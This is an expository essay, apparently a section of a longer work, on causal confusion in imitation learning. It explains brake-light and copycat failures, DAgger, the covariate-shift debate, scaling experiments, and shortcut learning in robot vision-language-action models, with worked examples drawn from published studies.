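This is a weaker kind of superstition than belief in the river. The mouse may be acting on an accurate estimate of the overall danger, and diving is the best response to what it can hear. The accuser is wrong about the odds and would choose differently if he knew them.

Mills also describes a model by Abbott and Sherratt in which animals learn over many trials. In the model, more chances to try a lucky charm make a believer more likely to give it up, but they can also turn a doubter into a believer, because some trials will go well by chance.

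### What patience can correct

In the example with two options, a test is worthwhile for any nonzero q, however small, if enough rounds remain. Fudenberg and Levine similarly conclude that very patient people will test and reject the lightning rule. They also concede that the belief about the river would collapse if crimes kept happening at some fixed rate while people became increasingly patient, because accusers would then have enough future opportunities to make a false accusation worth trying. The belief survives in their model because crime can become so rare that, at any given level of patience, testing the river isn't worthwhile.

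The objection therefore applies to beliefs about the learner's own actions in situations that recur often enough, given the learner's patience. The learner must also have some doubt about the belief, be able to see the result of a test, and have a chance to use that result later. A completely certain learner will never give up reward to test a belief, and even a patient learner cannot correct a belief whose consequences are invisible.

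Mesopotamian oaths show how much it matters whether a result is visible. Courts had litigants and witnesses swear oaths that invited the gods to punish lies, and Sasson reports that some people would not swear falsely. The threat of punishment resembles the lightning rule, since a single lie is enough to test it. But the gods had no deadline, so a liar's good health a year later did not disprove the threat. Sasson suspects that the Mesopotamians turned to ordeals partly because they noticed that divine punishment was slow.

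The river ordeal produced a quick verdict that was hard to check. Sasson recounts a land dispute from around 1800 BCE in which each side had a servant carry a millstone across the water. One servant sank, and his master lost the land. Onlookers could not tell whether the land had gone to the wrong owner, because people resorted to ordeals when other evidence had failed to settle a case. An accuser who sincerely suspected witchcraft would take a drowning as confirmation, though one who had invented the charge would know that an innocent person had drowned.

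Fudenberg and Levine's game fits the law rather poorly. The law concerns witchcraft, but the translation they quote mentions only "an accusation", and they have in mind something like a murder in a town square with a single witness. Their argument depends on the accuser having no control over when crimes happen. A malicious neighbor could allege witchcraft at any time, so testing the river would take only one step. They point out that people who keep making accusations lose credibility, so an accuser would still have few opportunities to use what they learned from a false accusation. Their result about rarely tested beliefs does not depend on what happened in Babylon, and they present the game as a loose illustration rather than as history. In the real courts, the lack of any independent check on the verdicts may have done more to preserve the belief.

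Belief in ordeals may even have produced evidence in its own favor in medieval Europe. From the ninth to the thirteenth century, courts settled some doubtful cases by having the defendant pull a ring or stone out of boiling water. Most defendants who did so were unharmed. Leeson argues in *Ordeals* that guilty defendants expected the water to burn them, so they confessed or settled beforehand. Priests concluded that anyone willing to go ahead was innocent and rigged the ordeal so that the water would not burn them. If Leeson is right, onlookers repeatedly saw innocent people come out unhurt, just as they expected. A guilty defendant could have discovered that God was not deciding the outcome only by putting his arm in the water anyway, and if he came out unharmed, he would have had good reason to keep quiet.

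## The brake light: causal confusion in imitation learning

A cloned policy learns only from recordings, so it can't test its predictions by acting while it learns. De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives camera images that show the windshield and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both learn to predict the driver's actions well, but only the network with the masked images drives well on the road. The other network has learned to brake only when the brake light on the dashboard is on. Since the light stays off until the car brakes, that network never starts braking.

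It may seem odd that an effect of braking can predict braking. The reason is that driving recordings are sequences, and people brake for more than an instant. Suppose the driver braked a moment ago for a pedestrian. The light is on now, the pedestrian is still in the road, and the driver is still braking because of the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues draw this as a causal graph in which the previous situation and action influence every feature of the present situation, while only some of those features influence the present action:

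- previous situation and action → pedestrian in view → braking
- previous situation and action → brake light

The brake light correlates with the driver's next action but does not cause it. Both depend on what happened a moment earlier, much as the barometer and the storm both depended on the weather front. Somebody who switched the light on and off by hand would soon see that the driver ignored it. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that correctly predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must have the right set of causes.

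### More information, worse driving

The dashboard example is hypothetical, so de Haan and colleagues built versions of it in five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained on each task with reinforcement learning.

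For each task, the researchers trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with two versions of the input. One version included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number among the sensor readings or as a symbol printed on the game screen. The other replaced the number with random noise or left the symbol off the screen.

All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. The rewards of networks that did not see the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while networks that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action was better at predicting the expert but worse at playing the game. A developer who compared the two on held-out recordings, the normal way to choose between models, would have picked the one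 that played worse.

De Haan and colleagues treat this combination of more information and worse performance as the telltale symptom of causal confusion. Because they had planted the misleading feature themselves, they also looked for the symptom in other researchers' results. They found it in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues cloned the navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V from 2.5 million frames of driving. Some of their policies received the car's recent positions as well as the current view, and others did not. Each policy drove ten times in each of eight places not in its training data. If the car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over for a while.

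| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between takeovers (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Takeovers per 100 meters | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions per 100 meters | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity here measures how badly a policy predicts the expert's actions. The policy with history predicted them better, but it went only about half as far between takeovers and had nearly twice as many collisions. This happened even though Wang and colleagues added random noise to the expert's controls every 30 seconds so that the recordings would include recoveries from mistakes.

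De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. The results are good evidence of the symptom, since all three measures of driving rank the policies differently than the held-out score does. But the collision rates varied a lot (the margins are ±5.72 and ±2.55), and the comparison doesn't show which feature the policy with history relied on. The likely candidate is the previous action, which the policy could infer from the car's last few positions.

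### Copying the last action

A toy example shows why training would favor such a feature. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 steps. The expert brakes on half of them, accelerates on the other half, and switches between the two on 50 steps. A policy that repeats the expert's last action is right on 950 steps, or 95 percent. But when the policy drives, it repeats its own last action. If it starts by accelerating, it will never brake, and it will agree with the expert only half the time.

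Suppose the policy also receives a camera image that is a little blurry, so that it correctly indicates whether to brake 94 percent of the time, with errors that are independent from step to step. A policy that used only the image would be right 94 percent of the time, both on the recordings and on the road. Training would still favor copying, which is right one percentage point more often on the recordings.

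Giving the policy both inputs doesn't help. When the expert was accelerating a moment ago and the image now indicates braking, the probability that the expert brakes is

0.05 × 0.94 / (0.05 × 0.94 + 0.95 × 0.06) = 0.45

The best guess is still that the expert will accelerate. The most accurate predictor therefore ignores the road, and would do so unless predictions based on the image were right more than 95 percent of the time.

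Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the *copycat problem*. They expect it wherever an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can recover the previous action from its input. To test this, they cloned experts that controlled six simulated robots, and gave each clone two successive observations. They then trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The clone was more predictable than the expert on all six robots. On the humanoid robot, the prediction error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.693 for the expert. Clones tended to earn less reward the more predictable they were relative to their experts. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones controlling a running robot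 never started to move.

Wen and colleagues point out that all of de Haan's experiments are copycat cases, since the added feature was always the previous action. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) describe a related problem with speed in policies they trained in the driving simulator CARLA. A car standing at a red light in one frame is almost always still standing in the next, so low speed is strongly correlated with not accelerating in the recordings. The cloned policies stopped too often and had trouble setting off again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the *inertia problem*.

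A driver needs to know the car's speed to decide how hard to accelerate or brake, so masking the speedometer is not an option here. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the part of the network that processes images to estimate the speed as well. They wanted this part to pick up visual cues such as free space and traffic lights, so that the policy would depend less on the speed reading.

### Letting the learner drive

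Small errors can do more damage in imitation than in ordinary prediction. Suppose a cloned policy drives for T steps and makes a mistake with probability ε on each step in situations the expert visited. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. But a mistake can take the car somewhere the expert never went, and there the policy may be wrong on every remaining step. The first mistake can come at any of T steps, with probability ε each time, and up to T wrong steps may follow it. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as large as T²ε.

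Ross, Gordon and Bagnell note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that plain cloning can have no better general guarantee, because on some problems its mistakes grow with the square of T. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the program is wrong one time in 100 when given the correct previous item, it makes one mistake on average in a sequence of 100. When it has to use its own previous answers instead, it makes about 29 on average, by Kääriäinen's formula.

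Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and repeat from step 2.

The expected extra cost is then roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterward. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But if a single mistake can ruin the whole drive, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

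Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to address compounding errors and did not describe it in causal terms, but it breaks the correlation that sustains copying. In the toy example, suppose the copying policy drives for 1,000 steps, accelerating all the way, and the expert marks the 500 steps that called for braking. The recordings already contained 500 steps that followed an acceleration, and the expert braked on 25 of them. The combined data contain 1,500 such steps, and the expert chose braking on 525, or 35 percent instead of 5. When the blurry image indicates braking, the probability that braking is right is now 89 percent instead of 45, so the new policy brakes.

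The car then stays stopped, like Codevilla's cars, because the copying policy never braked, so the data on what to do after braking have not changed. A second round corrects this too, because the car stands still for most of the drive and the expert chooses to accelerate about half the time.

The drawback is that a human expert would have to supply quick, precise controls for a car that doesn't respond to them, as *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) points out.

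### Searching for the right causes

De Haan and colleagues looked for a way to ask fewer questions. They considered asking none and using statistics to find the causes in the recordings instead. In MountainCar, the true causes of the expert's actions are two readings of the car's state, which shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's next action. The previous action, which was not a cause, shared 0.654 bits. This fell between the two true causes, so the strength of the correlation could not be used to identify them.

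A standard method called the PC algorithm instead tests whether a feature still carries information about the action once the past is known. All three features carried almost none, less than 0.03 bits. The car's present state follows from its past by fixed rules, so knowing the past makes the present redundant. The algorithm would therefore have identified no causes of the expert's actions.

The method in "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" considers every set of input features that could cause the expert's action. Each of the n features either is or isn't a cause, so there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. MountainCar has three features, which give eight graphs. For the Atari games, another network first compresses the screen into 30 or 50 numbers that ideally describe separate things, such as the position of the ball. Thirty features give more than a billion graphs, far too many to train a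 separate policy for each.

De Haan and colleagues therefore train a single network to act as all of these policies. For each training example, they draw a random list that marks every feature as on or off. The network receives the features that are on, zeros in place of the others, and the list itself, and learns to predict the expert's action. Afterward, anyone can turn it into the policy for a particular graph by fixing the list. A policy with the brake light on its list and one without it may predict the recordings equally well, so the choice between them requires an intervention. The researchers tried two:

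- *Episode returns.* Draw a list, let the corresponding policy act for a whole episode, and note the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature adds to the reward when the policy may use it. Later draws favor the features with high estimates, and the final policy uses the most probable list.
- *Expert queries.* Let a mixture of the policies act, pick out the situations in which they disagree most, and ask the expert about those alone. The final policy is the one that best matches the answers.

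The regression needs only one weight per feature, so it can handle 30 features without testing a billion graphs. It assumes that each feature contributes to the reward independently of the others.

When guided by episode returns, the search found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper, and after tens of episodes its policies did almost as well as policies trained without the previous action. On Hopper, an existing method called GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well. GAIL trains a policy in the environment until a second network can no longer distinguish its behavior from the expert's. Its learning curves were about the same with and without the previous action, so training in the environment seems to protect against this kind of confusion, though it takes many episodes. The comparison somewhat favors de Haan's search, which uses rewards that GAIL doesn't receive.

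With expert queries, the search earned more reward than DAgger from a small number of questions. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to perform well on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. But the search recovered only part of the performance lost by including the previous action in the input, and expert queries didn't work at all on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. Episode returns did work on the Atari games, and in Pong and UpNDown they removed the whole effect of the printed symbol. When the researchers scrambled the features that the search had rejected in Pong, the symbol changed but the ball and paddles stayed in place.

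These small numbers depend on having the right features to choose from. De Haan and colleagues tested this by rotating MountainCar's three readings so that each became a mixture of all three. The average reward was then −145 instead of −137 after 30 episodes, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries. A camera image of a street is mixed in the same way, and much of the work is separating it into meaningful parts.

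### Confounding or covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues agree that the failure occurs but deny that a confounder causes it. If there were a confounder, they argue, P(action | feature) would differ from P(action | do(feature)). In de Haan's benchmarks the learner can see everything that determines the expert's action, so the previous action adds no further information, no matter who chose it. Cloning will then find the right policy if it has unlimited data in which every combination of features occurs. The weather diary did not contain every combination, because the needle was never low without a front.

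In their view, the real trouble is covariate shift, which the learner's own mistakes bring about. They also report that plain cloning does well on the usual benchmarks:

| Task | Expert's average reward | Clone's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 |
| Hopper | 3554 | 3258 |

De Haan's clones also did well without the previous action as an added input, so these scores are weak evidence. Better evidence comes from Spencer and colleagues, who repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan, had reported poor results from cloning. They got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different types of model.

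Whether they are right depends on how much the learner can observe. In the toy example, suppose the image is perfectly clear. Copying still scores 95 percent, but following the image scores 100, and a capable network with enough training will learn to follow it. A weaker network might learn only to copy and fail on the 25 steps where the expert began to brake. For such cases, Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find out how often the learner gets into each situation, then weighting the recorded examples to match. On 500 steps in 1,000, the copying policy would need to brake after accelerating, so those 25 examples should count 20 times as much. This correction doesn't require querying an expert, but the expert's recordings must contain every situation the learner gets into. Where they don't, Spencer and colleagues agree that the learner needs an expert to query.

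Covariate shift changes how often each input occurs, but not what the expert would do given that input. When the image is blurry again, both change. If the last action was to accelerate and the image indicates braking, the expert brakes 45 percent of the time in the recordings, but braking is right 94 percent of the time for the same input when the copying policy is driving. The percentages differ because the expert could see the road clearly, which made its last action evidence about the road, while the policy's own last action is not. Giving those examples more weight or recording for longer can't raise the 45 percent to 94.

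Spencer and colleagues concede that if something hidden influences the expert, de Haan and colleagues are right that the policy will do poorly even with unlimited data. Spencer and colleagues' objection is sound for benchmarks in which the learner sees everything relevant, but real driving is seldom like that. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, mention a driver who reacts to honking that a learner with only cameras can't hear. In either case, the policy relies on a feature that is no reason for braking. The practical question is whether a better model and better use of the recordings could be enough to fix this, or whether someone has to provide information that the recordings don't contain.

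### Taking one's own choice as evidence

Hidden causes produce the delusion in the puzzle of the prize and the frog, where a model treated its own choice of box as proof of where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues show that the delusion can persist even after repeated failures. They consider a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model of this expert has to play 20 rounds without information about which arm is best.

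Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best arm as it is otherwise, so the loss is evidence against arm 3. But the expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, it multiplies the two factors and doubles its odds for arm 3 against any other arm. Its probability that arm 3 is best then rises from 20 to 33 percent after the loss. If it treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the probability falls to about 8 percent.

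Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of each version. Two of the three models that treated their own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm. All three that treated their pulls as interventions were mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

To train a model that avoids the delusion, Ortega and colleagues let it act and then have the expert show what the right action would have been. This resembles DAgger, but they point out that the expert's corrections are more necessary when something is hidden from the learner, because neither a more powerful model nor more recordings would remove the bias. When nothing is hidden, DAgger offers little advantage if the learner can already predict the expert exactly.

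Recordings can't replace the expert here, because once the model does something the recorded expert didn't do, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't solve the problem, since a different arm may have been the best one when that recording was made. The delusion matters less when the observations reveal most of what is hidden.

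A hidden cause may also be more or less common where the policy is used than where the expert worked. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that imitation can then fail completely. Suppose a clinic's records show that 70 percent of patients received drug A and 30 percent drug B. Every patient got the right drug for their blood type, but the records omit the blood types. A program trained on these records is then used at a second clinic, where it has each patient's blood type but no information about which type was more common at the first. It therefore can't determine which type needs which drug, and if it matches them incorrectly, every patient gets the wrong one. They also prove that a learner can still reach the best policy if it observes rewards, which in this example would mean data on whether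 patients at the second clinic recovered.

Knowledge of the causal structure can sometimes make up for missing variables. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated a four-legged robot navigating a maze in an unrecorded wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. Ordinary imitation methods learned to turn according to the compass, and almost never reached the goal once the wind behaved differently. Two new algorithms ignored the compass because Tagor and colleagues gave them a diagram of which variables affect which. Averaged over all the tasks in the study, these algorithms achieved about 90 percent of the expert's success rate.

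Ordinary events occasionally provide the missing intervention. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline records in which high prices and high sales occur together during the holidays. A program might conclude from these records that raising prices increases sales. But the cost of fuel also affects prices, and it presumably has no other influence on how many people want to fly. Sales after a change in fuel costs can therefore show the effect of price. Statisticians call a variable like fuel cost an *instrument*.

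### Fixes that don't need an expert on call

Several remedies are meant to avoid both repeated questions and long practice. Wen and colleagues devised one for copycat policies that uses only the original recordings. They train a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation of what it sees, and they train the policy to change that representation so that the prediction becomes harder. They also give the second network the correct next action, so that training does not reward the policy for removing information that the previous and next actions share, which the policy needs.

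Pfrommer and colleagues intervene only at the start, by running the expert from randomly chosen states. They record which features and later actions vary with the starting state. If no part of the starting state affects both a feature and one of the expert's actions, they hide that feature from the learner. The method doesn't require rewards or questions to the expert, but someone must be able to set the starting state, which is easier in a simulator than in traffic. They tested the method on two simple control tasks.

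People also reveal what matters to them by where they look. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tracked people's eyes during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving, and trained networks to respond most strongly to the parts of the image the person had watched. On the Atari games, including versions with the previous action printed on the screen, the method's improvement over plain cloning was 179 percent larger than the next best method's. In driving, it was 76 percent larger. The method assumes that experts don't look at irrelevant things, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts sometimes do.

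The simplest remedy is still to hide the misleading input, as covering the dashboard hides the brake light. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a version of this with robots in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. A large pretrained model controls the robot, and a human operator takes over when it is about to fail. A small added network learns the difference between the operator's action and the model's, so that it can correct the model. If this network is shown the model's intended action, it can learn to cancel that action, and it must then learn the operator's whole action from a few examples. Guo and colleagues prove that more data cannot remove this problem. With two hours of human data, withholding the model's action raised the robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket from 10.0 to 53.3 percent.

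Covering the dashboard works only if somebody already knows the light is the problem. Guo and colleagues observe that every known case of causal confusion has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another. The one general fix they note is asking the expert, which is resource-intensive.

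## Whether more recorded data cures causal confusion

Recordings are far cheaper than an expert on call, so it would help if a large enough collection could replace the expert. The success of language models offers some hope that it could. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in an enormous fixed collection of text, which amounts to behavioral cloning with the writers as experts, and the models have improved steadily as they and the collection have grown. In 2022, the AI researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued that scaling up in this way could still leave a model confused about causes.

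### Shorts, ice cream and the sun

Suppose people tend to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines, and a model learns from records of clothes and purchases that leave out the weather. In Kirk and Krueger's example, a person in shorts buys ice cream 90 percent of the time on a sunny day and 25 percent of the time on a dull one. How well shorts predict ice cream therefore depends on how many of the days with shorts are sunny. Suppose 90 percent of them are sunny in one town and 20 percent in another. The chance of ice cream on a day with shorts is then

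- 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.835 in the sunny town
- 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.38 in the dull town

A model trained on the same number of days with shorts from each town would predict the average, 61 percent, which is 23 points too low for the sunny town and 23 points too high for the dull one. More records from the two towns would only bring its prediction closer to 61 percent. Records from a hundred other towns would change the average, but no single number would be right for every town.

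Statisticians call this *concept shift* rather than covariate shift because the relation between shorts and ice cream itself differs from place to place. Kirk and Krueger conclude that varied data isn't enough. Either the mix of places in training has to match the place where people will use the model, or the records need a label, such as the town's name, so the model can learn a separate answer for each.

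A label would correct the forecast but not any advice based on it. An ice cream seller who handed out free shorts would probably sell no more than usual, because the shorts wouldn't change the weather, just as forcing the barometer's needle down wouldn't. Kirk and Krueger suggest that shorts might even slightly reduce sales, because people wearing them are cooler.

They expected trouble mainly when developers let a model trained on fixed records choose actions, because its actions would create situations like the free shorts. They thought causal confusion would probably stop models from reasoning with human concepts. They thought it was less likely to stop models from becoming highly competent, but likely enough to take seriously.

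### Replies to the argument

Owain Evans, another AI researcher, replied that people who write about the world also write about causes. To predict text well, a model has to learn general principles, such as that correlation is not causation, and particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides. It might also be able to predict what happens when a model like itself starts to act. Evans said he had learned most of his own science from books and papers, not controlled experiments. The response was that models would probably learn to imitate how people talk about causes, but might not apply that knowledge reliably or use it in their internal reasoning.

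Another reply is that predicting data well is equivalent to compressing it, and a coincidence compresses badly because the learner has to store an exception every time it fails. As models improve, fewer strategies can match their accuracy, and the true causal structure is always among them. This argument holds only if the coincidence fails somewhere in the records. In the weather diary, the needle never dropped without a front, so the false account of the barometer compressed the diary as well as the true one.

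A neural network can also infer things that nobody recorded. The calculation above gave the model one day at a time, but a language model reads long passages. Suppose a passage describes ten days with shorts in a single town, and people bought ice cream on eight of them. That record is about 38 times as likely in the sunny town as in the dull one. A model that started at even odds would now assign a 97 percent probability to the sunny town, and would raise its forecast of ice cream purchases on the next day with shorts from 61 to 82 percent.

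This is a good answer to the claim that pooled data can't fit any one climate. It doesn't help the ice cream seller, because 82 percent is still a forecast for days when people choose to wear shorts. Kirk and Krueger's side similarly argued that a model can infer possible hidden variables, but confirming which inference is right requires labels or interventions.

Kirk and Krueger's worry about competence has not held up well. Language models now carry out long tasks with tools, in situations that no writer ever described. But after training on fixed text, developers now also train models with reinforcement learning on the models' own actions, and Kirk and Krueger had expected some such further training to be essential. The competence of today's models therefore doesn't show whether more recorded data alone would have removed the confusion. Answering that would require experiments that vary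 the amount of data and the size of the model.

### Cloned game players

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, ran such experiments with recordings of people playing dozens of 3D video games, including DOOM, Quake and Minecraft. They collected more than 8,300 hours of play at 20 frames a second, with every key press and mouse movement, and trained policies with between 150 million and 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

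Each policy saw its previous actions as well as the screen, so it could learn to copy them. At 20 frames a second, the next action is nearly always the same as the last. Yue and colleagues could have hidden the earlier actions, but policies that saw them played more like people, who hold a key for a while before switching.

They first studied a toy version of the brake-light problem. A small network receives five inputs: whether an obstacle is present, whether the brake was on a moment ago, and three random numbers. It learns from a driver who brakes exactly when there is an obstacle, and obstacles stay for several steps. The researchers scored each network by comparing two situations that separate the inputs:

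c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.1 in the second scores about 2.2. Reversing the probabilities gives a score of about −2.2, and a perfect network's score is infinite. All the networks with at least one nonlinear layer came close to the right rule, and those with more layers did so faster. A purely linear network made no progress, which is surprising because it can represent the right rule.

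In this toy world, the obstacle predicts braking perfectly, but the light gives the wrong prediction whenever an obstacle appears or disappears. The recordings already include these errors, so a network can learn from them not to rely on the light, and its depth only affects how quickly it does so. Spencer and colleagues expected plain cloning to succeed in this situation.

Nobody can list the true causes of a gamer's key presses, so for the large policies Yue and colleagues measured only how much a policy's predictions changed when it was given different frames. They replaced some of the frames it had seen with frames from another scene in the same game and left its record of past actions alone. They calculated the change as a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the probability of pressing a key fell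 from 0.9 to 0.5 after the swap, the divergence would be 0.37. If it fell only to 0.89, as it might in a policy that mostly copied its last action, the divergence would be about 0.0005.

Yue and colleagues trained policies of four sizes on five amounts of data, up to about 7,000 hours. The score generally rose with policy size and amount of data, except with the smallest amount, about 30 million frames. They also saw pronounced copying with little data, and much less after they used more data and added a separate small network to turn the main network's output into key presses and mouse movements.

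This is good evidence that scale reduces one kind of causal confusion, but the evidence about depth comes mostly from the toy experiment. From smallest to largest, the four large policies had 10, 20, 9 and 22 layers, so the second largest was the shallowest. The score also kept rising when a policy trained for too long and began to predict new recordings less well, so more reliance on the screen is not always an improvement.

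Prediction error fell smoothly with more data. By the curve Yue and colleagues fitted for the largest policy, halving the part of the error that data can remove takes about 19 times as much data. The curve levels off slightly short of perfect prediction, as one would expect if something not on the screen influences the players or they sometimes act at random.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the score counts everything on the screen as a legitimate reason to act, so a driving policy that braked whenever a dashboard light appeared would score well.

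### Robots that ignore their instructions

In many robots, the misleading feature appears in the camera images. A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. The largest open collection of demonstrations, Open X-Embodiment, has more than a million episodes.

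*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes three models trained on that collection. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three consistently started picking up a coke instead. The training data included demonstrations of both tasks, but in separate parts. Xing and colleagues attribute such failures to how the collection was assembled. Different groups recorded the parts independently, each with a narrow range of scenes, cameras and tasks. A policy can therefore recognize the part from the background and infer the likely tasks without using the instruction.

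They work out how strongly the task and the viewpoint depend on each other when two equally large parts have no tasks or viewpoints in common. Within each part, tasks and viewpoints vary independently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dependence is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two parts, measured in bits. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the dependence is 1, so the viewpoint gives the task away completely. If each part has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the dependence falls to 1/3. The number of episodes does not appear in the formula, so recording more of the same leaves the dependence unchanged. Giving the parts tasks and viewpoints in common can lower it to zero.

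More variety can also make results worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoints. When they tested a model on new combinations of task and viewpoint, its success rate dropped to zero.

A small amount of well-chosen data did much better. Xing and colleagues further trained π0, a large pretrained robot model, on demonstrations with two objects, each filmed from a different camera. When they switched the cameras, the model succeeded 20 percent of the time and often went for the object it had seen from that camera in training. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 75 percent and eliminated the wrong choices, even though the new recordings didn't show either of the first two objects from the other camera. The researchers had set the viewpoint independently of the task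 by filming one object from both positions, which is an intervention on the nuisance variable.

The choice of model also affects causal confusion. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same demonstrations of two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. π0 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint, rather than the one requested, in 99 percent of trials, and its successor π0.5 did so in all of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did so, but it completed the requested task in only 10 percent of trials. Neither the size of the underlying vision-language model nor its general performance predicted how well a robot ignored the misleading viewpoint.

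Gerigk and colleagues reduced the problem by training a second network to predict the task from the model's visual features, while training those features to make that prediction harder. Because the visual signal kept changing, the instruction became the more reliable cue. This worked for π0, but π0.5 still followed the viewpoint about 90 percent of the time in one of three training runs. Its average success on the original combinations also fell from 66 to 45 percent.

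*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that even varied data may not be enough without a suitable training objective. The researchers altered the viewpoint, background and image quality of existing recordings. A model trained on this enlarged collection to imitate actions succeeded in 38.2 percent of tests with changes to the camera, lighting, background or image noise. They also trained a model on the same kind of data to predict what would happen next in the task, using a description that stayed the same when the appearance changed. That model succeeded in 69.1 percent of the tests.

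A robot can also see the right object and still reach for the wrong place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues swapped the requested object with another on the table. Five of the six models they tested went almost exclusively to where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, even though the part of its network that processed the object's name was drawing information from the object's new position.

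Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction could influence the arm. One runs through the image and helps the model find the named object, and the other runs directly from the instruction to the action. With neither route blocked, π0.5 reached the right object in 29 of 200 trials with moved objects. It reached the right object 64 times with the direct route blocked and never with the image route blocked. In the original scenes, it still succeeded in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. When an object is always in its usual place, finding it in the image and going to its memorized location produce the same movement, so the demonstrations don't favor the first. Zhang and colleagues improved the robot's behavior without further training by strengthening the effect of the image route and removing that of the direct route.

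Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, made a milder change by placing a few unrelated objects on the tabletop. As a remedy, they trained the model to attend to the image regions that matter for the task. A separate network, trained on people's annotations, marked those regions. The table compares success rates in the four studies before and after each remedy.

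| Study | Change at test time | Usual training | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerigk and colleagues, π0 | Two tasks swap viewpoints | 0% | 48% |
| Kim and colleagues, their own base model | Two groups of tasks swap viewpoints | 0% | 58% |
| Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 | Requested object swaps places with another | 16.6% | 40.8% |
| Sun and colleagues, π0.5 on a coffee task | Unrelated objects on the table | 58% | 85% |

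The last row is the weakest evidence of causal confusion. The added objects didn't contradict anything the model could have learned from the demonstrations, and a policy may do badly in a cluttered scene because the scene is unfamiliar. In the other rows, the test breaks a specific correlation from training, and the robots' errors show which cue they were following.

These tests are also severe, often with only two tasks and a perfect correlation in the final round of training, so they don't show how often robots fail in ordinary use. They do show that a model trained earlier on large collections of images, text and demonstrations can still pick up a false cue from a few hundred new recordings.

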